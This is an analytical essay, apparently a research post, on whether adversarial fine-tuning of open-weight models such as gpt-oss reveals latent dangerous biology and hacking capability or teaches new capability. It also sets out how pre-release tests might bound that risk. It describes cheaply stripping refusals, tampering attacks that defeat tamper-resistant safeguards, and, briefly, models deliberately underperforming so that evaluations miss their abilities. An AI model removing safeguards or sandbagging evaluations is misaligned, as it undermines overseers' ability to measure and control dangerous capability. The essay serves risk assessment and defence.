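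Halving is also a weak intervention. If OpenAI had dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in only one document would have had a 50% chance of disappearing, but a fact that appeared in ten would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The remaining half would still contain nearly all the common knowledge of the subject, and the losses would mostly be rare details that a test may never cover.

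The two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect of the missing documents. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without web access, OpenAI reports 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini, so gpt-oss seems to have fewer facts stored in general. If it still matches o4-mini on biology, the biology tests may depend less on stored facts than on reasoning, where the two are close. Missing documents wouldn't much affect tests of that kind. Settling the question would require a copy of gpt-oss pretrained on the unreduced data, like the unfiltered twins in the filtering experiments.

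If the researchers are right that adding data back would do little, it is because gpt-oss had already learned most of what the data contain, which means the reduction had failed to keep that knowledge out. If filtering had worked, an attacker would still have something to teach the model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did lack the knowledge, and they resisted fine-tuning on hazardous text for a long time. "No quick wins" can therefore describe either a model that is hard to teach or one that has little left to learn, and only the hard-to-teach model is safer than an unfiltered one.

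### A test of revealing more than of teaching

OpenAI's method was good at finding capabilities that gpt-oss already had. It removed the refusals, let the model use tools, and used some of the best training software available to reward its successes. But reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, and gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of it. The researchers said beforehand that they didn't expect dramatic changes in general capability. The small gains suggest that gpt-oss had little latent capability left for this method to bring out, at least in cybersecurity, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model could learn from material it had never seen.

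The researchers also describe the training data as relatively small and incomplete in the skills they covered. The hacking challenges, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no real attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a model couldn't have learned such skills directly from them. The tools were basic, and the researchers cite work in which more elaborate set-ups, with a main agent handing tasks to other agents, improved performance.

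The study is still informative about teaching. The protocol exercises were an attempt to build up a weak skill, and the solutions from the early version of o3 came from outside the model. Both had disappointing results. A full test of teaching would also have included continued pretraining on a large body of specialised text, which the assumed attacker's budget would have covered.

### METR's review

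Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its methods. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. These materials concerned o4-mini, on which OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning before it experimented on gpt-oss. METR (2025) published its account in October.

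METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though the figures in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for drawing out more capability, but only two of the six for additional tests. Including those from other reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11.

One of METR's urgent requests was that OpenAI report how many failures were refusals and how many came from a lack of capability. OpenAI responded by including results for the version trained only to stop refusing. Without those results, readers would have little way of knowing that most of the jump in scores on the long written answers did not come from biology training.

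METR also asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI has published expert baselines, but it hasn't said which of them a model would have to beat. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of experts at debugging protocols, but without the thresholds, readers can't tell how much more improvement would have changed OpenAI's decision.

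The review was narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain, which would probably have excluded a long pretraining experiment. METR wasn't asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also didn't cover retraining by someone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

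That example matters to the question of teaching because a company with a legitimate interest in biology would have good data, expert staff and a reason to spend money on training, and it might not think of its work as risky. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also raise dangerous capabilities, but their experiment didn't include retraining on the start-up's scale.

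METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that these terms didn't change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

### How the comparison has aged

o3 was already a modest benchmark when the study came out. In July 2025, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. The result that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore placed it below a model that OpenAI considered safe on this measure, and also some way behind the strongest systems of the time.

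Models have since become much more capable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22%. The gpt-oss study used only the 101 questions from this test that don't need images, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

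Refusals still complicate such comparisons. In a report on another pre-release model, SecureBio notes that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests, but scored higher than the new model on those they answered. Counting only answered questions could overstate a model's ability if it refuses the harder ones. Testers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by removing its refusals and asking all the questions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

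The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since release, but the means of training them have improved. The strongest teacher model that OpenAI's researchers mention using for the hacking challenges was an early version of o3. Someone repeating the experiment now could use demonstrations from far more capable models, and the four-point ceiling the researchers found might no longer hold.

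## Does it matter for risk whether a capability was revealed or taught?

OpenAI's test did far more to reveal what gpt-oss could already do than to teach it anything new. How much this limits the test depends on whether a taught capability is as dangerous as a latent one. People who disagree about this often have different attackers in mind.

### Who can get at the capability

More people can reveal a capability than can teach one. Removing refusals takes few training examples and no knowledge of the hazardous subject, and thousands of models without refusals are already online. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from open-weight models. To teach a model a new capability, an attacker has to find material that covers it, tell good material from bad, and usually train for longer.

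In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 200 could get a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and 5 could teach it a missing capability. If each person who gets the capability has a 1% chance of causing harm, the expected number of harmful incidents is 2 when the capability is latent and 0.05 when someone has to teach it.

But weights are easy to copy. If each of the five has a 20% chance of posting the retrained model, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does, and then all 200 can download it. As precedents, Casper and colleagues cite open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and they report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The 20% figure may be too high for someone planning an attack, who has good reason to keep quiet, and too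 low for a hobbyist who wants attention.

Revealing a latent capability can also take expertise, even though removing refusals is easy. In the password experiments, good demonstrations often brought out far more capability than mediocre ones, and an attacker who doesn't know the subject can't write good ones.

### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. By this standard, it matters where a capability comes from, because a latent capability is released with the weights, while a taught one comes partly from the fine-tuning data. Anyone with that data could use it on another model of similar ability.

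Suppose Model E is already public and a developer is deciding whether to release Model F. These are their invented scores on a test of hazardous knowledge:

| Stage | Model E (already public) | Model F (new) |
|---|---|---|
| After refusal removal | 20% | 40% |
| After training on hazardous documents | 55% | 57% |

Releasing Model F would give an attacker without the documents 20 points more than Model E does, but would give an attacker who has them only 2 points more. Judging the release by the 57% alone would overstate its effect, because most of the danger already existed.

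The argument assumes that both models learn about equally well from the documents. If Model F reached 75% instead of 57%, its release would add 20 points for the attacker with documents too. A test of latent capability wouldn't show that F learns better than E. This could realistically happen, since the models that Raghavendra and colleagues had trained in multi-step reasoning could reportedly make better use of new facts. A developer that releases a model that learns better is responsible for some of what other people teach it.

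The estimated added risk of a release also depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model's. Each release looks like a small step compared with the latest model, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

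According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument about taught capability can be abused in the same way. If every developer reasons that an attacker could have trained someone else's model, none takes responsibility for all the models becoming easier to train.

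### Which safeguards would help

Refusal training affects only what a model will say, so it gives no protection once someone has removed the refusals, whereas filtering the pretraining data affects what the model knows. If a developer finds that most of a dangerous gain from fine-tuning came from latent capability, it can filter more strictly and pretrain again, which is expensive, or keep the weights private. If most of the gain came from the fine-tuning data, changing the model may achieve little, and restricting access to that data makes more sense.

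Guerra suggests something similar for biological data. She told Axios that much drug company data is proprietary and so already restricted, and that open tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). In her RAND interview, she mentions human genome data as a precedent because researchers can use it under access rules that protect privacy.

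Filtering prevents latent capability less completely than this division suggests. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it can keep a model from learning whole fields of science or engineering, but that it does not durably prevent simple tendencies, such as toxicity, or knowledge of some niche scientific topics. Whether it can keep a model from learning to hack is an open question, they write, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. For the protein models, though, fine-tuning that cost less than $80 reversed the average effect of filtering.

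Some safeguards work equally well whether fine-tuning revealed the capability or taught it. Guerra's team also recommends three of these: screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, watching for early signs of misuse, and tracing attacks quickly enough to deter people from trying.

### Does the final system matter more?

Whether a capability was revealed or taught matters for risk because it affects how many people can bring a model to a dangerous level. But if an attacker can do so at an affordable price, the model is dangerous however it acquired the capability. OpenAI took this approach to its worst-case test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and it seems right for estimating how bad things could get.

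Another objection is that revealing and teaching differ only in degree, since the same rare answer counts as latent or missing depending on how many attempts someone can make. The danger doesn't change suddenly at any particular number of attempts, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on the label. The resources required still matter, though, and a developer could report how much data, expertise and money it took to reach each level of performance.

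Search tools do more to undermine the distinction. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models answered questions well without retraining when the prompt contained the right scientific abstract.

In one harmless example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. Over six rounds, the cost fell to $422 per gram, below the previous record of $698. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper by the laboratory that held the record. The team improved its biological materials at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the paper and the tools.

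Tools can also supply skills that a language model lacks. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could manage initial interactions with specialised biological software, which could make such software accessible to people with less expertise. These interactions were well short of designing anything dangerous.

A model can look up a fact only if someone has published it where the model can find it, and the same documents would be the obvious material for teaching the model that fact. If the facts are public, an attacker can get many of them through search, so it matters less whether the model had them stored. If they aren't public, an attacker without the documents can't supply the facts through search or training, so a model that already knows them is a much bigger problem.

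### What the computing costs

Teaching sounds expensive, but the computing often isn't. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens. A run of that size takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

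A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the training run in about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. At $2 an hour, renting the chip would cost less than $20. Maiwald and colleagues' figure of about $50 leads to the same conclusion. These estimates don't show that the training would succeed, and the filtered models substantially resisted a run of this length.

Revealing a capability by training the same model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take under a minute and cost about 3 cents. Teaching in this comparison uses 600 times as much computing, but the $20 cost would deter hardly anyone. Teaching a model ten times the size with ten times as much text would still cost less than $2,000.

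People's time is a much bigger expense than chip rental. If none of the text repeats, 300 million tokens come to perhaps 225 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 15,000 hours, more than seven years of full-time work. Few attackers would read everything, but even checking a sample requires someone who can tell a correct passage from a plausible mistake. O'Brien and colleagues' harmless substitute reportedly cost $200,000 or more, about 10,000 times the chip rental.

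A capable AI model could help write or check the training material, but an attacker who can get such a model to cooperate on a dangerous subject has less need to teach another one.

The attacker also needs a way to tell whether the training worked. A falling loss shows that the model is getting better at predicting the training text, which may be wrong. A program can often check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, but checking an answer in biology may take an expert or a laboratory. An attacker with easy access to both needs the model less.

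### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

These arguments all assume that a more knowledgeable model would make an attacker more likely to succeed. By early 2025, models were scoring very well on tests of biological knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was less clear whether a novice with such a model could do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do without it.

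*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

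The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). On individual tasks, the AI group did better at four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

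The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the real rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

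When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The AI group got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 monitored steps more often than the internet group. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models don't provide a huge benefit, but they may still provide a useful one.

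The result also gives a rough idea of how much gpt-oss could have helped a novice at the time, because participants could use o3, which beat OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the company's tests. It is much weaker evidence about what current models could do.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't.

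But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that much of the trouble started before anyone touched the equipment. They reexamined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

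The success rate at the hands-on stage therefore looks like 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. More than half of those 29 still failed, so good advice wouldn't have removed the practical difficulties.

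Some of the bad advice came from the models themselves. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts.

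The trouble with poor prompts suggests that some of the capability was latent for novices. A model that answers correctly only when a question is well phrased has the knowledge, but someone who can't phrase the question that way doesn't benefit. According to the Hindustan Times, novices using AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have had older models, which would account for part of the gap. But if much of the gap comes from how people ask, training a model to handle clumsy questions better could help novices without adding biological knowledge.

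### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people who worry about AI overrate written knowledge. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax programme. Scientists at one institute designed the weapon and sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and the process still had to be adapted to local equipment and conditions.

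She adds that much tacit knowledge is spread across teams and organisations, and that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes much more work. A novice also can't tell which of a model's instructions are wrong. If she is right, extra knowledge in a model would help a novice little, whether fine-tuning revealed it or taught it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, call the need for tacit knowledge a flawed assumption. Their counterexamples of people without formal expertise include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out an attack with a bomb and guns in 2011. That attack is little evidence of whether he could have grown and handled a pathogen.

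Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in more detail in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio article that treats tacit knowledge as a range of skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a whole protocol reliably at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented at years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

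Most of those students had teachers, which is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point. But the trial gives Jia and colleagues some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without instruction from staff, although the researchers had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. However, only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, and no participant had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one process. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest routes, which no one could safely demonstrate in public.

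The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. The Soviet programme was trying to produce a weapon at industrial scale, while SecureBio is worried about someone who would settle for much less.

AI models also seem to lack some of the judgment at the difficult end of SecureBio's range. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics records, without telling them what the laboratory did next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

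This is a small benchmark from a single company. Each agent attempted each task once, and the grading treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, although other choices may also have been good. Still, it is a useful example of latent capability that isn't easily available to everyone who has the model.

### Which attackers does the distinction matter for?

Whether a capability was revealed or taught matters most for people who have a motive and a modest budget but don't know the hazardous subject. They can download a model that doesn't refuse requests, but they probably can't assemble good training data or judge whether the training worked, and they can't look up facts that nobody has published. So a capability could help them only if it is already latent in the model, and even then a lack of laboratory skills may limit them.

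A capability that spreads from trained biologists to the general public could be dangerous even if biologists have almost never misused theirs. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that few people with the skills to carry out a biological attack want to, since the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year and such attacks are extremely rare. But suppose that one adult in a million would attempt an attack if they had the skill. The expected number of attackers would be 0.25 among the about 250,000 people who earn these PhDs over 25 years, and 260 among the roughly 260 million American adults.

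The difference between revealing and teaching is smaller for a trained biologist, who can recognise good training material, and the computing is cheap. But someone who understands the documents well enough to select them may not gain much from a model that has learned their contents. The model would help more with subjects outside the biologist's specialty, where the biologist is closer to a novice.

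A well-funded group like OpenAI's assumed attacker can both reveal latent capabilities and teach new ones, so a developer worried about such a group shouldn't be very reassured to find that a capability isn't latent. The group could probably also train some other open-weight model, so the comparison between Models E and F matters more here than the price of training. A state with its own scientists and models needs any particular release even less. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

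For protein models, the distinction makes little difference whoever the attacker is, because the retraining data are largely public and computing is cheap. Hacking may be partly similar because the attacker needs less expertise to judge the results, though training gpt-oss on hacking exercises barely improved it.

Ordinary users don't train models, so they depend on what other people upload. If the biology start-up in METR's example published its retrained model, the capability it had taught would be latent in the new weights, and anyone who downloaded them would only need to bring it out.

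## What can a fine-tuning test before release rule out?

When a developer fine-tunes its own model for a dangerous task and the score stays below some threshold, the developer may conclude that nobody else could raise the score above that threshold. OpenAI reasoned roughly like this about gpt-oss.

The score from a fine-tuning test can't by itself rule out that someone else could get a higher one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing a model only with prompts gives a lower bound on the worst it could do. Fine-tuning the model raises that bound, but it remains a lower bound. If a model scores 40% after fine-tuning, someone else might still be able to get it to 60%.

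If the developer's team gets the model above the threshold, the test shows that fine-tuning can do this. If the team fails, the developer can't conclude that an attacker would fail too without also assuming that the team's data, skill and computing power at least match the attacker's, that the test covers the skills an attack would need, and that no later method or tool will change the result.

### Does the tester match the attacker?

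A large AI company's test may miss an attack that works, even though the company has better engineers and more chips than almost any attacker. Casper and colleagues note that the result of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the contents of the dataset. Trying every combination would cost far too much. Casper and colleagues also list ways of modifying a model that researchers have hardly studied as attacks on tamper-resistant models, such as deleting some of its weights or merging its weights with another model's.

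Suppose that each reasonable attempt at fine-tuning has a 2% chance of getting a model above the threshold. A team that makes 10 independent attempts will see all of them fail 82% of the time. If outsiders then make 200 attempts, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds, even if none of them is any better at it than the developer's team. In fact, 10 failures out of 10 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt. (Real attempts aren't independent, because people copy each other's methods, so the outsiders' advantage is smaller than this.)

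Research on tamper-resistant safeguards suggests that people also stop attacking their own work too early. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce such safeguards often report that the safeguards withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which proposes standard tests, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in which each paper chooses its own attacks and measures of success. These papers tested whether safeguards hold, not how capable a model can become, but a developer that wants to release its model has a similar reason to stop early.

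Engineering skill also can't replace data. The biology start-up in METR's example might have fewer machine learning experts than OpenAI but much better biology data.

### Will the result last?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that better training methods could make an open model much more dangerous after its release. A developer that keeps its weights private can repeat the test whenever methods improve and restrict the model if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict the model, so repeating the test can only help other people prepare.

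Better tools can also improve a model's test results without any change to its weights. For example, a model that fails a test with a basic browser may pass it two years later with better search software.

### Which premises does a test of revealing support?

A latent capability takes little data to bring out. If a company's team removes the refusals, trains the model on good demonstrations and lets it use tools, the team has probably done at least as much as an attacker without specialised data could do. A thorough test for latent capability therefore supports the premise that the tester matches the attacker, as long as the attacker lacks such data. Its result should also remain fairly reliable over time, because the published weights are fixed and later methods can only bring out more of what they already contain.

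If an attacker does have specialised documents, the developer needs to test how much fine-tuning can teach the model. The result depends mostly on the training material, so a team that never trained the model on such documents has learned very little about what they would add. The result also goes out of date faster than that of a test for latent capability, because people keep producing new datasets and stronger models whose outputs can be used for training. Teaching has no natural ceiling, so a developer can only measure how much the model learned with a particular budget and set of documents.

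Both kinds of test are needed to support the premise that the test covers the relevant skills, because an attack may depend partly on skills that the model has but doesn't use well, like the agent skills that seemed to limit gpt-oss on hacking, and partly on facts that it never learned.

It is hard for one training run both to correct a model's underperformance and to show that the capability was already there. Redwood Research discusses capability-specific fine-tuning, which means training a model on the dangerous task being tested. The tester uses one set of tasks for training and another for measuring the result. If the two sets overlap too much, the model may learn the task during training, so the tester can't say that the capability was there before. If they overlap too little, training may not correct whatever makes the model underperform on the test. Redwood Research gives the example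 of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If a model holds back on only one of the ten, and that task is in the test group, the model gets no training that would correct this.

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also lead the tester to underestimate a model's ability. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suits it and score lower.

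### A test that reports both

The experiments on password locks, unlearning and filtered data suggest how a developer could measure separately how much fine-tuning reveals and how much it teaches. The developer would choose a hazardous subject, write questions about facts that can't be worked out from one another, and then collect documents that cover only half of those facts.

The team would score the model after refusal removal, again after light fine-tuning, and a third time after continued pretraining on the documents. The light fine-tuning would use a few hundred examples from other subjects to train the model on the answer format and any tools. The team should repeat this fine-tuning after the continued pretraining, because training on documents can disrupt how the model responds and make it look less capable than it is.

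A second model, of similar size and design but known to lack the knowledge, would go through the same stages. In this invented example, Model G is the one that the developer wants to release, and Model H is the comparison model, whose pretraining data left the subject out:

| Stage | G, facts in the documents | G, held-out facts | H, facts in the documents | H, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
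| After refusal removal | 30% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| After light fine-tuning | 42% | 42% | 6% | 6% |
| After continued pretraining | 66% | 47% | 52% | 8% |

Light fine-tuning raised Model G's score by 12 points without supplying any of the facts, so that gain counts as revealing latent capability. Fine-tuning on the documents then raised the score by another 24 points on facts the documents contain and 5 points on facts they leave out.

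The documents didn't contain the answers behind those 5 points, so either fine-tuning helped Model G recover facts it had partly learned in pretraining, or the facts weren't as independent as the developer thought. Model H had no partly learned facts to recover, so its gain of 2 points on the held-out facts must come from clues in the documents or from better guessing. That leaves about 3 of Model G's 5 points for recovered facts. On the facts in the documents, subtracting the same 5 points from the gain of 24 leaves about 19 points that the documents taught. These subtractions are rough, because a model already trained on a subject may also be better at using clues.

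Model H's score on the facts in the documents rose from 6% to 52%, which also shows that the documents and the training method can teach a model. Without Model H, if Model G had stayed at 42%, the developer couldn't have told whether Model G was hard to teach or the team had trained it badly. OpenAI had this problem with the protocol-debugging exercises, where gpt-oss scored below the median expert and the score didn't explain why.

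Researchers have tried most of the parts separately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for evaluating a model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI reported results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing. Greenblatt and colleagues used light fine-tuning on models whose hidden abilities they already knew. The held-out facts come from Deeb and Roger's work on unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues retrained filtered language models on hazardous text and compared them with an unfiltered one. None of these studies put one model through the whole sequence.

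The comparison model is the most expensive part, because a filtered copy of a frontier model would cost about as much to pretrain as the model itself. A developer could use a smaller filtered model, though it may learn more slowly. The developer could also add harmless invented facts to the documents, as Kaplan and colleagues did with invented places. No model can have seen these facts in pretraining, so testing for them would measure how well the model learns from fine-tuning, but not how much it remembers about the real subject.

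The computing for the continued pretraining would be cheap by comparison. At the chip speed and price used in the earlier estimate, training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 300 million tokens of documents would cost about $250. The cost could perhaps be several times that, because a very large model has to run on many chips at once, which leaves some of their capacity unused.

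The test is itself risky because it produces a model more dangerous than the one the developer means to release. The team would have to guard those weights closely and publish the scores and the resources used, but not the documents.

With results like Model G's, a developer could say that people without specialised material are unlikely to get much above 42%, and that a team with documents like these might reach 66% or more. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than "nobody can push it above the threshold". The developer should also leave a margin for what the test missed. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability level that triggers concern has to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because restricted access and built-in safeguards can reduce the risk only while the developer controls the model. They also note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds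 specific to open-weight models.

### What developers report

Most developers don't publish even a test of whether fine-tuning reveals latent capability. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documents reported any test of the model after deliberate tampering. To the researchers' knowledge, gpt-oss was also the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They acknowledge that developers may run tests they don't report, but outsiders can't check those.

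Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. No shared standard required such evaluations.

In a RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four approaches, which they call "proportional evaluation", and check whether developers followed them for 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Developers followed all four for one family and none for most of the others.

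Developers became more cautious later in 2026, especially about hacking. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. China's commerce ministry had meanwhile proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

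Reducing a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether someone could restore it. If Tencent or Moonshot only trained the finished model to do worse at hacking, the unlearning experiments suggest that a little fine-tuning could undo much of the change. If they left hacking material out of pretraining, an attacker would have more to teach. Testing the model only as released would not distinguish these cases. Ding and Anderson describe what the companies removed and reviewed, but not how the models performed after adversarial fine-tuning, though a news report might omit those results even if a company had them.

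Moonshot's results are a reason to want a fine-tuning test before release. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the company removed dangerous cyber-related data and still produced a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. The filter may have missed a lot, or a model that is very good at ordinary programming may be able to work out much of hacking by itself. Either way, a high score before any adversarial fine-tuning means the capability is not merely latent, and fine-tuning could raise the score further.

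In July 2026, after releasing its open-weight model Inkling, the American company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It describes an approach that combines safety testing of the model with staged releases and research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Staged release slightly eases the problem of fine-tuning methods developed after the test, because the developer can watch what a limited group does with a model before giving up control of the weights.

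Independent testing is growing too, but much of it measures how models behave by default, not after fine-tuning. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan that measure behaviors such as cheating on tasks and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Zico Kolter, the company's chief scientist, says that a business hosting an open model needs to know it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. Those defaults matter to the business, but an attacker can change them by retraining the model.

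### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones affects how much a missing test matters. If open models were years behind, a developer could point to closed models that people had already used widely without disaster. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but their sources for this estimate are from 2024 and 2025.

More recent comparisons mostly suggest a shorter lag, though its length depends on the test. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a broad capability index,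 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 often came first on some tests of long-running agent work, but it came tenth on the Vals Index, which concentrates on practical agent tasks.

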